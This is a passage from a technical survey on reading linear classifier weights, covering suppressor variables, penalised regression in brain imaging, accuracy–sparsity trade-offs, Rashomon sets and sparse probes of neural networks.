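The earlier formula for two features suggests that suppressors matter most where features share much of their noise. If each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation within a class, the suppressor's weight is |c| times as large as the other feature's, where c is the correlation between the two features within a class. The suppressor's weight is therefore a tenth as large at c = 0.1 and nine tenths as large at c = 0.9.

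### A simulation with a strong distractor

Haufe and colleagues extended their two-channel example to 64 channels in an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor (a disturbance unrelated to the label) appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the label, but a classifier could use it to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The signal made up 10% of the mixture, the distractor 60% and random noise across all channels 30%.

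They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 examples each and trained logistic regressions, choosing λ by cross-validation. They then measured how closely different maps of the 64 channels matched the true signal pattern:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Each channel's correlation with the label | 0.87 |
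| Each channel's covariance with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns calculated from the three classifiers | 0.96–0.99 |

Penalties brought the weights much closer to the pattern. L2 helped more than L1, probably because a strong L2 penalty turns the weights towards the difference between the class averages. But all three classifiers still had large, mostly negative weights in the upper right corner. These weights hardly changed from dataset to dataset, so they would have been significantly different from zero, and repeating the study would not have exposed the mistake.

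Correlation did worse than covariance because the distractor lowers a channel's correlation with the label without changing its covariance. Suppose the label is 1 or −1 and a channel records the label plus noise with a variance of 1. Its covariance with the label is 1 and its correlation is 0.71. If another channel also contains a distractor with a variance of 6, its covariance is still 1, but its correlation is only 0.35. The correlation map therefore understated the signal in the upper left corner.

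Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that the false patch of weights resulted from their choice of distractor. The simulation is good evidence that the problem can be severe, but little evidence of how common it is. The problem was milder in one of their real datasets. They recorded electrical activity in the visual cortex of an anaesthetised macaque together with functional MRI of the surrounding tissue, and looked for the weighted sums of the two that correlated best. The MRI weights were noisier than the corresponding pattern, but they were large around the electrode, where one would expect the signal, so someone who read them directly would have found roughly the right place.

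### Artificial signals in real recordings

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples of Haufe and colleagues were specific cases with weak signals. They used a five-minute recording from electrodes implanted in the brain of an epilepsy patient resting with closed eyes. They cut it into short trials and randomly labelled each trial A or B. After removing faulty data, they had 116 trials from 38 electrodes. They then added an artificial signal to the A trials at chosen electrodes, so they knew which electrodes contained information about the label.

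The signal's strength ranged from 1 to 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trial, and the number of electrodes with a signal ranged from 2 to 38. For each of the 285 combinations, the researchers trained a support vector machine, which usually gives every electrode some weight, and a sparse method called multiple kernel learning, which can drop whole electrodes. They ranked the electrodes by weight and counted an electrode as a false positive if it ranked high but contained no signal.

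False positives occurred when the signal was weak but not when it was strong. The sparse method produced fewer, and they rarely reached the top ten with either method. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can in some cases be trusted as a proxy for the difference between two conditions.

Testing each electrode separately produced false positives too, at signal strengths above 4, probably because the researchers limited only the false discovery rate, which allows some false selections when there are many real signals. Separate tests are therefore an imperfect standard for judging weights.

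The 285 combinations make the study's reassuring result look more broadly supported than it is, because they all use the same background noise from one patient. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda also report that typically only 2% to 20% of the electrodes respond to a given condition in real recordings of this kind. Of the 19 values they tried for the number of electrodes with a signal, only 2, 4 and 6 fall within that range. If six electrodes have a signal, the top ten from a classifier that gives every electrode some weight must include at least four without one.

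### Why the two studies reached different answers

The studies differ in how much noise the channels shared. Haufe and colleagues concentrated a strong distractor in two corners of the grid, so the noise in those corners rose and fell together. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda added their signals at electrodes chosen without regard to position, and they acknowledge that they did not vary the correlations between electrodes. In the two-feature formula, these correlations determine how much weight a suppressor gets.

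Signal strength does not appear in that formula at all. For the best possible linear classifier, a stronger signal would leave the suppressor's relative weight unchanged. False positives could disappear in the second study because a support vector machine finds its weights differently. Its weight on a feature is proportional to

(weighted average of the feature in A trials) − (weighted average in B trials),

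where only the trials that are hardest to classify count. For an electrode without a signal, this difference comes from noise alone. For an electrode with a signal of height m, it is m plus a difference due to noise. Suppose noise never contributes more than 0.3 in either direction. At m = 0.2, an electrode without a signal can have a weight of 0.3 while one with a signal has 0.1. At m = 1, the first can still reach only 0.3, and the second has at least 0.7. Once the signal separates the trials by a wide margin, the classifier gains little from cancelling noise.

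Haufe and colleagues' classifiers never reached that point. Their signal was the label, 1 or −1, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Even a classifier that extracted this signal perfectly would have been right only 84% of the time, and less often if any distractor remained in the score.

A highly accurate classifier can still have misleading weights. In the paper that proposed the statistical association property, Wilming and colleagues used the same grid for a benchmark, with the label itself as the signal. They raised the signal's share of the mixture from 0% to 8% and divided the rest equally between distractor and noise. At 8%, unpenalized logistic regression classified nearly all the held-out examples correctly but had substantial weights in the upper right corner.

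The benchmark also compared the weights with other ways of rating features. Its main score is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel with a signal gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen pixel without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Patterns came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. Permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens the predictions, levelled off at about 0.6. It rated the corner with only the distractor above the corner with only the signal. That is a mistake by the benchmark's standard, but not if the question is which features the model relies on.

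The test favoured patterns because the data followed the linear forward model they assume. The benchmark included no penalised classifiers, so it does not measure how well sparse weights would do. Wilming and colleagues call the effect of suppressors in practice "hard to estimate", expect it to differ between fields, and recommend that researchers run simulations that resemble their own data.

### How a strong L1 penalty keeps suppressors out

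A strong enough L1 penalty offers some protection. The first standardised feature to enter the lasso path is the one with the largest covariance with the label. A pure suppressor has zero covariance with the label, so it can enter only after another feature has received a weight and added its noise to the score.

For two features and a squared-error loss, the entry point is easy to calculate. Let c₁ be the first feature's correlation with the label and r its correlation with the suppressor. While only the first feature is in the model, its weight is c₁ − λ, and the covariance between the suppressor and the prediction errors is |r|(c₁ − λ) in size. The suppressor enters when this reaches λ, which happens at

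λ = c₁ × |r|/(1 + |r|).

Since |r| is below 1, λ must fall to less than half the value at which the first feature entered before the suppressor enters. In the earlier two-channel example, the first channel enters at λ = 0.83 and the suppressor at λ = 0.25. A short list from a heavily penalised lasso is therefore less likely to contain suppressors than a longer list from the same data. Cross-validation often chooses a weaker penalty, because suppressors improve prediction by cancelling noise.

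Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, proposes taking this into account when choosing λ. The proposal needs a number for how interpretable a map is. Kia compares the direction of the weight vector with that of the true map by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The interpretability of a method is the average cosine over many resampled training sets. Kia shows that it equals the product of two other quantities:

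- **Reproducibility** is the average cosine between the resampled maps and their combined map.
- **Representativeness** is the cosine between the combined map and the true one.

In the two-channel example, Kia takes (1, 0) as the true map because only the first channel differs between the classes. The best classifier's weights, (1, 2), then have an interpretability of 1/√5, or about 0.45. A lasso strong enough to remove the second channel raises interpretability to 1 but lowers the prediction score from 0.988 to 0.929.

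In real data the true map is unknown, so Kia replaces it with the difference between the average recordings of the two classes. The test data came from 16 people who looked at faces and scrambled faces while sensors measured their brains' magnetic fields. When Kia chose λ for prediction alone, the first person's map had an interpretability of 0.26. Giving prediction and interpretability equal importance raised this to 0.63 and lowered the prediction score from 0.81 to 0.78. For the second person, both criteria led to the same result, with an interpretability of 0.60. The gap between weights and class differences can therefore vary widely between people doing the same task.

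The cosine also falls when a classifier omits relevant features, so a low score does not prove that suppressors are present. Suppose the true map has 100 equally strong features, and a sparse classifier gives equal weights to 25 of them and zero to everything else. The cosine is √(25/100) = 0.5, although every selected feature is correct. Omissions may also explain why the sparse method in Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's study had fewer false positives than the support vector machine but a lower average cosine (0.58 against 0.66). Using the score also assumes that the marginal question is the right one, because a difference between class averages stands in for the truth.

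### A disputed classifier of childhood maltreatment

Price, Albaugh and colleagues (2021), in *Examination of the association between exposure to childhood maltreatment and brain structure*, trained an elastic net on data from 384 people aged 18 to 21. Given a randomly chosen person with a history of maltreatment and another without, the classifier gave the first the higher score 71% of the time. It used 27 brain measurements, such as the thickness and surface area of parts of the cortex. The researchers concluded that maltreatment is associated with structural differences throughout the brain.

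Winter, Goltermann and colleagues (2021) replied in *Interpreting weights of multimodal machine learning models* that the classifier also had access to socioeconomic status, cognitive functioning, psychiatric symptoms, age, gender and the scanning site. The maltreated group had lower socioeconomic status and more psychiatric symptoms, so these features could account for much of the 71%. They added that a brain measurement with a large weight may be a suppressor. They asked for a classifier trained on the brain measurements alone, to see whether it predicts about as well, and for evidence that the result holds across sites, ages and genders.

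Their objection about accuracy is strong, because the full model's performance does not show how much the brain measurements contributed. Their objection about suppressors is weaker, since they do not identify any brain measurement as a suppressor. The scanning site is a more obvious candidate. Winter and colleagues note that it had a non-zero weight and treat it as a confounder. But if one scanner makes the cortex look slightly thicker, a classifier can use the site to correct the thickness measurements. Or maltreatment may have been more common among participants at some sites. Comparing the frequency of maltreatment across sites would help to distinguish these explanations. A model with only brain measurements would remove the site as a suppressor, but one brain measurement could still cancel noise in another.

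A later study by some of the same critics makes chance another plausible explanation. In *Gray matter correlates of childhood maltreatment lack replicability*, Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2025) tested the association between maltreatment and grey matter in 3,225 adults from three groups. They ran 18 analyses with different definitions of maltreatment and different subgroups. No analysis found a voxel that was significant at p < 0.001 in all three groups. When they pooled all the participants, 5,122 voxels were associated with maltreatment, but none remained once they accounted for a diagnosis of depression.

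These results concern separate associations in other people, so they cannot explain why the elastic net selected its 27 measurements. However, they make it risky to treat the weights as established markers of maltreatment.

### Checking each weight against the feature's own association

A reader with access to the data can look for suppressors without settling how common they are. The check compares what the model does with a feature to what the feature reveals by itself:

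1. Multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation.
2. Calculate each feature's correlation with the label, with a confidence interval, preferably on data not used for training.
3. Compare the two numbers, including their signs.

| Weight | Correlation with the label | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Clear, same sign | The model uses the feature, and the feature is a marker for the label. Part of the weight may still serve to cancel noise. |
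| Large | Close to zero, narrow interval | The feature is probably a suppressor. |
| Large | Clear, opposite sign | The model uses the feature to correct others that overlap with it, like age in the wage model. |
| Large | Wide interval that includes zero | The data cannot distinguish a weak marker from a suppressor or a chance selection. |
| Zero or small | Clear | Other features already supply the information, or the penalty favoured a near-duplicate. |
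| Zero or small | Close to zero, narrow interval | There is no sign that the feature matters to the model or is a marker by itself. |

To find the feature whose noise a suspected suppressor cancels, the reader can remove the other features one at a time, retraining the classifier each time. In the two-channel example, the suppressor's weight drops to zero when the first channel is removed. If several channels contain the same noise, the reader may have to remove them together.

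The width of the confidence interval matters because a feature can be associated with the label even when the association is not statistically significant. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error of an estimate is about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 examples and 0.09 for the 116 trials in Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's study. With 116 trials, a feature with a true correlation of 0.1 would usually look unrelated to the label. In Kia's data, a test for clusters of differences between faces and scrambled faces found nothing significant in any of the 16 people, even though classifiers could tell the two apart. It would have been wrong to conclude from that test that every feature in those classifiers was a suppressor.

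With many features, some unrelated ones will also pass a significance test by chance, so the reader should correct for the number of tests.

Researchers can also compute each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of with the label, which gives the pattern. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* does this for a model that predicts age from the connections between brain regions. The researchers interpret the covariance between each connection and the predicted age instead of the raw weights.

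Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only features that both influence the model and are associated with the label. A biologist looking for markers could reasonably start from that shorter list, but someone auditing the model still needs to see every non-zero weight.

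## How much accuracy a readable model costs

A penalty that sets weights to zero leaves fewer for an auditor to check, but it can also discard information and so reduce accuracy. The size of that loss varies a great deal between datasets.

### Six penalties on the same Alzheimer's scans

Dubois and colleagues reported one of the larger losses in accuracy. They used 270 MRI scans from a research database, 122 of people with Alzheimer's disease and 148 of healthy people. The features were the amounts of grey matter in 311,341 voxels. They trained logistic regressions with six penalties on 132 scans and tested them on the other 138. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients and the share of healthy people classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

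| Penalty | Strength of L2, L1 and TV | Balanced accuracy | Correct scans out of 138 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.855 | 118 |
| L1 | 0, 1.0, 0 | 0.584 | 82 |
| Elastic net | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.772 | 107 |
| L2 + TV | 0.1, 0, 0.9 | 0.784 | 109 |
| L1 + TV | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.801 | 111 |
| L1 + L2 + TV | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.787 | 109 |

With the L1 penalty alone, the classifier was not significantly better than chance. Adding total variation (TV) to L1 substantially improved accuracy (p = 0.0002), but adding it to the elastic net made no significant difference. The L2 classifier correctly classified about nine more scans than the one with L2 and TV, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Dubois and colleagues report no test of L2 against the elastic net.

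The table has only one setting for each method, so most pairs of rows differ in both the kind of penalty and its strength. L1 had a strength of 1.0 by itself and 0.1 in every combination. With a better choice of λ, L1 alone might have scored higher than 0.584 on these scans. L2's lead might have been smaller or larger if cross-validation had chosen the strengths separately for each method. Although the results are good evidence about these six classifiers, they are weak evidence of how much sparsity reduces accuracy in general.

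The maps differed more clearly. L2 gave an irregular pattern that Dubois and colleagues call meaningless. With L2 and TV, the map was smooth and had a large area of negative weights in the temporal lobe, mostly on the left, which included the hippocampus and the amygdala. Less grey matter there points to the disease, as expected. The map also had positive weights around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities of the brain. Dubois and colleagues suspect that tissue shifts as the brain shrinks, so that patients have grey matter where healthy people have white matter. If so, the positive weights don't mean that Alzheimer's disease adds grey matter there.

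The elastic net's map was scattered. When the L1, L2 and total variation (TV) penalties were combined, most of the regions from the L2 and TV map remained but became smaller. The temporal area shrank to the hippocampus, and the right hippocampus disappeared. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the L1 penalty and advise caution with sparse patterns. The L2 and TV classifier and the three-penalty classifier each classified 109 scans correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to trust the map without the right hippocampus over the map with it.

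### Brain data on which sparsity or structure helped

Varoquaux, Kowalski and Thirion (2016), in *Social-sparsity brain decoders*, found that spatial penalties improved predictions. They wanted most of the benefit of TV without its long computing times. Their method, social sparsity, changes the soft-thresholding step of the lasso so that a weight survives more easily if its neighbours are large. Each step replaces wᵢ by

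wᵢ × max(0, 1 − λ/Nᵢ), with Nᵢ = √(wᵢ² + 0.7 × sum of the squared weights of the six nearest voxels).

At λ = 0.4, an isolated weight of 0.3 becomes zero, but a weight of 0.3 whose six neighbours are also 0.3 becomes 0.12. The formula needs no inner loop, but it doesn't correspond to any known penalty, so the method is a heuristic.

Varoquaux and colleagues compared four classifiers on two tasks. The first was to tell apart 14 pairs of object types from recordings of five people looking at objects, and the second was to predict gender from anatomical scans. A combination of TV and L1 was the most accurate on average, followed closely by social sparsity and then GraphNet. A support vector machine was much less accurate on average, but all four were about equally accurate on the anatomical scans. GraphNet was 4 times as fast as TV with L1, social sparsity was 3 times as fast as GraphNet, and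 the support vector machine was 20 times as fast as social sparsity.

The support vector machine ran at its default setting. For the other methods, the researchers chose λ by cross-validation and averaged the weights from eight fits, which may explain part of these methods' lead. Social sparsity also gave the most compact maps, but its map for telling faces from houses omitted the left parahippocampal place area, which is known to respond to places. The same area was weak in the TV map and spotty in GraphNet's.

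Sparsity without spatial structure can also improve predictions. *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding* reports that the average accuracy of lasso classifiers trained on magnetic recordings of 16 people rose as the penalty strength λ increased towards 1, but the maps became significantly less reproducible.

### When to expect a loss

An idealised calculation shows how the outcome depends on the spread of the signal and the number of examples. Take two equally common classes and 10,000 independent features. The class averages of each feature differ by some number of standard deviations, and the squares of these differences add up to 9, so the best possible rule is right 93% of the time. Suppose that training weights each feature by the difference between its class averages in the training data, as a very strong L2 penalty nearly does. With n training examples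 per class and p features in the rule, the accuracy is about

Φ(D²/(2√(D² + 2p/n))),

where D² is the sum of the squared differences for the features in the rule, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Examples per class | All 10,000 features | Five features that contain the whole signal | Any five features, if the signal is spread evenly over all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
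| 50 | 59% | 93% | 51% at most |
| 5,000 | 89% | 93% | 51% at most |

If five features contain the whole signal, a short rule is much better than one that uses all 10,000 features when data are scarce, because small random errors in the other 9,995 weights add up. The five are easy to find, since their class averages differ by more than six times the standard error even with 50 examples per class. If the signal is spread evenly across all the features, a short rule is nearly useless however many examples there are.

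The accuracy lost by using fewer features also depends on how correlated their noise is. Suppose ten voxels record the same signal, and in each the class averages are one standard deviation apart. One voxel alone gives an accuracy of 69%. If the noise is independent between voxels, averaging all ten raises this to 94%, so keeping only one loses 25 percentage points. If the noise has a correlation of 0.9 between voxels, the average reaches only 70%. Dropping nine voxels then loses about one point, but the choice of which one to keep is nearly arbitrary. A short list can therefore lose the least accuracy when it is least informative about which features contain the signal.

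The Alzheimer's scans probably resemble the case of a spread-out signal with independent noise. The disease affects tissue in many places, and Dubois and colleagues did not smooth the images, so averaging over many voxels should help. They suspect that the L1 penalty is inefficient in such cases.

### Why the λ that predicts best keeps useless features

Hesterberg and colleagues distinguish between choosing λ to predict well and choosing it to identify the relevant features. Some useless features with small weights are usually acceptable for the first goal, but not for the second. A calculation with uncorrelated features shows how much the two choices of λ can differ.

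Suppose that 5 of 100 features have large true weights and the rest have none, and let τ be the standard error of each unpenalised weight. Soft thresholding shrinks each of the five useful weights by λ, which adds λ² to its squared error. The total squared error is lowest at about λ = 1.4τ, where it is 20τ². But at that λ, each of the 95 useless features has a 16% chance that noise gives it a weight larger than λ, so about 15 of them stay in the model. Raising λ to 2.6τ reduces this to about one but nearly doubles the total error, to 39τ².

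More data would not shorten the list, because the best λ for prediction falls along with τ, leaving about 15 useless features. For 50 features, four of them useful, the same calculation gives about ten. This is close to the average of 11.1 that Schemet and colleagues found in their simulation with 600 patients. With 75 patients, the average was only 6.4, probably because the useful weights were not yet large compared with their standard errors. A heavier penalty then harms prediction less, because the most it can do is remove what those weights contribute.

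The conflict arises because the lasso uses one number, λ, for both selection and shrinkage. If the analyst selects features at λ = 2.6τ and refits them without a penalty, the total error falls to about 13τ², lower than the lasso's at its best λ. The relaxed lasso, which Hesterberg and colleagues describe, uses one λ to select the features and a smaller one to estimate their weights. This works less well when the useful weights are small, because the larger λ removes some of them too.

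Analysts can also choose a single λ by a stricter rule. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) compares three of them:

- The one-standard-error rule finds the lowest cross-validated error, adds one standard error to it, and takes the largest λ that does not exceed this limit.
- The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) minimises n log(RSS/n) + k log n, where n is the number of examples, k the number of selected features and RSS the sum of squared errors.
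- The extended BIC adds 2k log p, where p is the number of candidate features, and so allows for the size of the search.

BIC selected far too many features when there were no more examples than features. In simulations with 80 features, five of them relevant, it selected between 50 and 61. A model with that many features can fit the training data almost perfectly, and the logarithm of a nearly zero error is so negative that it outweighs BIC's penalty on the number of features.

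Hidmi and Weinstein (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework*, separate the two goals differently. They fix λ, then use the size of each lasso weight to estimate the probability that the feature is irrelevant. This avoids selecting features by the order in which they enter the lasso path, which misses many relevant features when false selections are kept rare.

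### Choosing λ for accuracy and stability together

Brain imaging researchers often care whether a map would look similar if they had scanned slightly different people. Conroy, Walz and Sajda (2013) point out in *Fast Bootstrapping and Permutation Testing for Assessing Reproducibility and Interpretability* that classifiers with the same accuracy can differ in this respect. In *Sparsity Is Better with Stability*, Baldassarre, Pontil and Mourão-Miranda (2017) therefore tried choosing λ partly for stability.

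Their data came from 16 men who looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures in a scanner. This gave 1,344 images of 122,128 voxels each. They trained classifiers on 15 men and tested them on the 16th, leaving out each man in turn. To compare two maps, they counted the voxels selected in both, subtracted the number expected by chance, and divided by the size of the larger map. Without the correction for chance, two random maps that each keep 84% of the voxels would overlap by about 84%. They then chose the penalty strengths that brought accuracy and corrected overlap closest to the point where both equal 100%. Stability alone would be a poor criterion, since a classifier that always selected the same voxel would be perfectly stable.

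Each cell in the table gives the result of choosing by accuracy alone, then the result of choosing by accuracy and overlap. The sparse Laplacian is similar to GraphNet.

| Method | Accuracy | Voxels kept | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 86.3% → 82.1% | 0.6% → 0.3% | 52% → 59% |
| Elastic net | 88.0% → 84.1% | 84% → 3% | 2% → 81% |
| TV + L1 | 85.9% → 81.0% | 12% → 3% | 20% → 67% |
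| Sparse Laplacian | 87.1% → 81.7% | 11% → 1% | 35% → 52% |

The elastic net's map shrank from most of the brain to 3% of the voxels, and these were largely the same whichever man was left out. The four methods also agreed much better with one another on the main regions, which included visual areas and the anterior cingulate, an area associated with emotion.

The loss of accuracy is probably real. All four methods lost between 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points, and although Baldassarre and colleagues report that these losses were not significant, their test did not account for the same 16 men appearing on both sides of the comparison. Overlap may also be lower in new samples than reported, because any two training sets shared 14 of their 15 men.

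Corrected overlap has its own bias, which would favour a small map even if the brain's response were widespread. Two identical maps that each keep a share s of the voxels can score at most 1 − s, so a perfectly stable map of half the brain scores only 50%. Baldassarre and colleagues acknowledge that tasks involving a large network will probably need less sparse solutions.

They also tried the correlation between weight maps as the criterion instead of the overlap. With the sparse Laplacian, this kept 3.3% of the voxels with a corrected overlap of 75%, and accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. But the elastic net kept 88% of the voxels under the same criterion, since dense maps can also correlate well. The analyst still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for stability. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes MOSS, which computes the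 best available compromises among accuracy, sparsity and stability for rule-based models.

### The Rashomon set and "the features the task needs"

When many short rules predict about equally well, choosing one of them loses little accuracy but shows little about which features matter. Breiman (2001) considers linear models that use five of 30 features. Of the roughly 140,000 possible sets of five, many usually give models with an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrates this with three equations that together use 14 different features.

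The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, showed how to find it for sparse linear models, including logistic regression. They count a set of at most k features as a member if the best model on those features has a loss, including a small L2 penalty, of at most (1 + ε) times the lowest possible. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the problem into two branches, one where a given feature must be in the model and one where it must be out. It computes a lower bound on the loss of the models in each branch and, if that bound is above the allowed loss, discards the branch without examining its models.

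Running many branches at once on a graphics processor makes this fast enough for some large problems. On data about 2,300 molecules with 89,989 features, Liu and Lodi took 34 seconds to find the best five-feature rule and prove that no better one exists, and 37 minutes to do the same for 45 features. A much smaller simulated problem, with 500 strongly correlated features and 500 examples, took 72 minutes, so difficulty doesn't depend on size alone.

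In another simulation, ten of 1,000 features were relevant, and neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.9. Liu and Lodi collected the 1,000 best feature sets and counted how often each feature appeared. The most frequent features were the relevant ones, except that feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600. These two features had similar importance scores, so the data hardly distinguished them. An exact search removes the errors of an approximate algorithm, but it can still select the wrong feature when the data don't clearly favour the right one.

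A task may not have a single list of features it needs. Suppose the Rashomon set consists of two rules, one that uses genes A and C and another that uses B and C. Good prediction then requires C and at least one of A and B. Either rule alone would make A look necessary and B useless, or the reverse. Which features are needed also depends on the tolerance, on which other features the researchers measured and on whether the model must be linear.

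It is more careful to report a feature's importance as a range. For each model in the set, Liu and Lodi calculate how much the loss rises when they remove the feature's contribution, and they report the smallest and largest rise. If the smallest rise is zero, some good model can do without the feature. In the Alzheimer's study, a classifier without the right hippocampus was as accurate as one that used it, so the region is not necessary for that level of accuracy, but it may still contain plenty of information about the disease.

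### Whether there is a trade-off at all

Rudin argues that for most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes, very sparse models predict about as well as complicated ones, contrary to Breiman's view that accurate models generally have to be complicated. She reasons that noise makes complex models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones, many of which perform about equally. If the set of good models is large and simple functions can approximate complex ones, the set probably contains a simple model. In Rudin's own work on very noisy records from New York's power grid, no complex method predicted manhole fires and explosions better than logistic regression. Because engineers could understand the logistic models, they gave comments that helped correct the data, which improved overall accuracy.

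In Rudin's view, images and language are different because the input practically determines the label, and large neural networks are far ahead there. Breiman's comparison of single decision trees with forests of many trees partly supports this distinction. The forest reduced the error from 12.4% to 3.4% for recognising letters, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% for predicting diabetes. However, it also halved the error on breast cancer data. Rudin adds that the tree-building method of the time did not find the best possible trees.

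The argument is weaker for sparse linear classifiers than for simple models in general. Rudin counts small decision trees and additive models as simple, and considers linear models too simple for many problems. Having many equally accurate short rules also doesn't prove that short rules are accurate enough. Suppose 100 independent features each explain 0.5% of the variation in an outcome. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten of them, all equally accurate. Each set of ten explains only 5% of the variation, while the full model explains 50%.

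How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on whether any simple model is nearly as good as the best complex one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) proposes the Rashomon ratio, the share of a model class (by volume) that is accurate, as a guide to how simple a class one can use. Rudin and colleagues suggest running several very different algorithms on the data as a quicker check. If they perform about equally, a simple and accurate model may exist. The check is only suggestive, but it takes little work compared with searching for the best sparse rule.

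Some recent sparse linear models lose almost no accuracy. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (2025) introduces uniLasso, which requires each weight to have the same sign as the feature's own association with the outcome. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025), a uniLasso model of coronary heart disease used fewer than half as many features as the lasso, and their test errors differed by only 0.001. The sign rule makes the weights easier to explain, but it can reduce accuracy when one feature corrects another. In the earlier example, where the two features have correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 with the label and 0.8 with each other, the unrestricted weights explain 27.8% of the variance, while the best model without a negative weight explains 25%.

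*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects to the idea of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for another reason. That idea assumes that making a model simpler makes it easier to interpret, but any feature in even a simple model may be a suppressor, so the model has no unambiguous interpretation without knowledge of how the data arose.

This argument is right about the data question, as the Alzheimer's study illustrates. The elastic net classified 11 fewer scans correctly than L2, yet Dubois and colleagues found its scattered map of very limited relevance. The argument doesn't refute Rudin's claim, which concerns the model question. Whether a readable model is worth the lost accuracy therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. In the two-channel example, someone looking for the source of the signal might accept the higher error rate of a rule without the suppressor,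 while a patient who depends on the predictions would be better off with the rule that uses both channels.

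## Whether sparse classifiers show what a neural network represents and uses

When researchers train a linear probe on a neural network's activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output), the probe's weights describe the probe completely. But the network doesn't use the probe, and it processes the same activations with its own weights. If a sparse probe detects French text from three neurons, the network may not use those three, or it may use a thousand others.

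A probe is fitted to a network's activations as it would be to any other data, so near-duplicates and suppressors can mislead a reader here as they do with genes or voxels. Researchers can use it to test whether a neuron's activation carries information about the language of a text. To learn whether the network uses that neuron to predict the next French word, they have to examine the rest of the network's computation, or change the neuron and observe the output.

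### A sparse layer inside the network

This gap disappears if the sparse classifier is part of the network. Many networks end with a linear layer, which scores each class by a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this layer with one trained with an elastic net penalty and left the earlier layers unchanged. They chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 20 features per class were enough, compared with 2,048 in the original layer.

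They then tested each layer with only its top features, meaning the ten with the largest weights for images and the five with the largest weights for text, and again with only the remaining features:

| Task | Final layer | All features | Top features only | Remaining features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
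| Ten types of scene | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten types of scene | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

In the dense sentiment classifier, the five features with the largest weights were almost useless by themselves, and the classifier did just as well without them. Looking only at those features would have revealed very little about how the classifier worked. In the sparse version, five features accounted for all of the classifier's performance.

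Wong and colleagues also tested whether people could predict what the image classifiers would do. Annotators saw pictures of five features that a layer used for some class, with their weights but without the class name. They then had to pick which of three photographs the model gave the highest probability for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Part of this gap is probably because five features are a much larger share of 20 than of 2,048.

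In more than 30% of the sparse image classifier's mistakes, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. This is direct evidence about the model because, as Wong and colleagues write, the selected features "entirely determine the model's behavior".

However, the network with a sparse layer is a new model, and what is true of it may not be true of the original. Wong and colleagues checked this in one case, a classifier of toxic comments that its developers had retrained to stop it from treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer showed that the classifier now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the classification to non-toxic 74% of the time with the sparse layer and 62% with the original dense layer. Both models therefore had the problem, but a separate test was needed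 to establish this for the original.

A sparse final layer also leaves the earlier layers unexplained. Each of the 20 features comes from a long computation, and a reader has to infer its meaning from images or words that activate it strongly.

Researchers have since tried to make layers in the middle of a network sparse too. One approach is to train a transcoder, a wide layer with few active units that approximates an existing layer. If the approximation is poor, its units are poor evidence of what the original layer does. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, point out that with K active units, a transcoder's output is a weighted sum of only K fixed vectors. Their alternative activates a few whole linear transformations out of tens of thousands, so its outputs are less restricted. In four language models with up to 3 billion parameters, it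 approximated the original layers more accurately than transcoders did at the same level of sparsity.

### Probes on a few neurons

Most research leaves the network as it is and reads it from outside. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes that could use at most k neurons, with k as low as 1. They studied seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and more than 100 properties of text, such as its language, its grammar or the occupation of a person it mentions. (Researchers in this field often call such properties "features", but here a feature is an input to the probe.)

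Their simplest method took three steps:

1. For each neuron, calculate its average activation when the property is present and when it is absent.
2. Keep the k neurons with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic regression on those k neurons.

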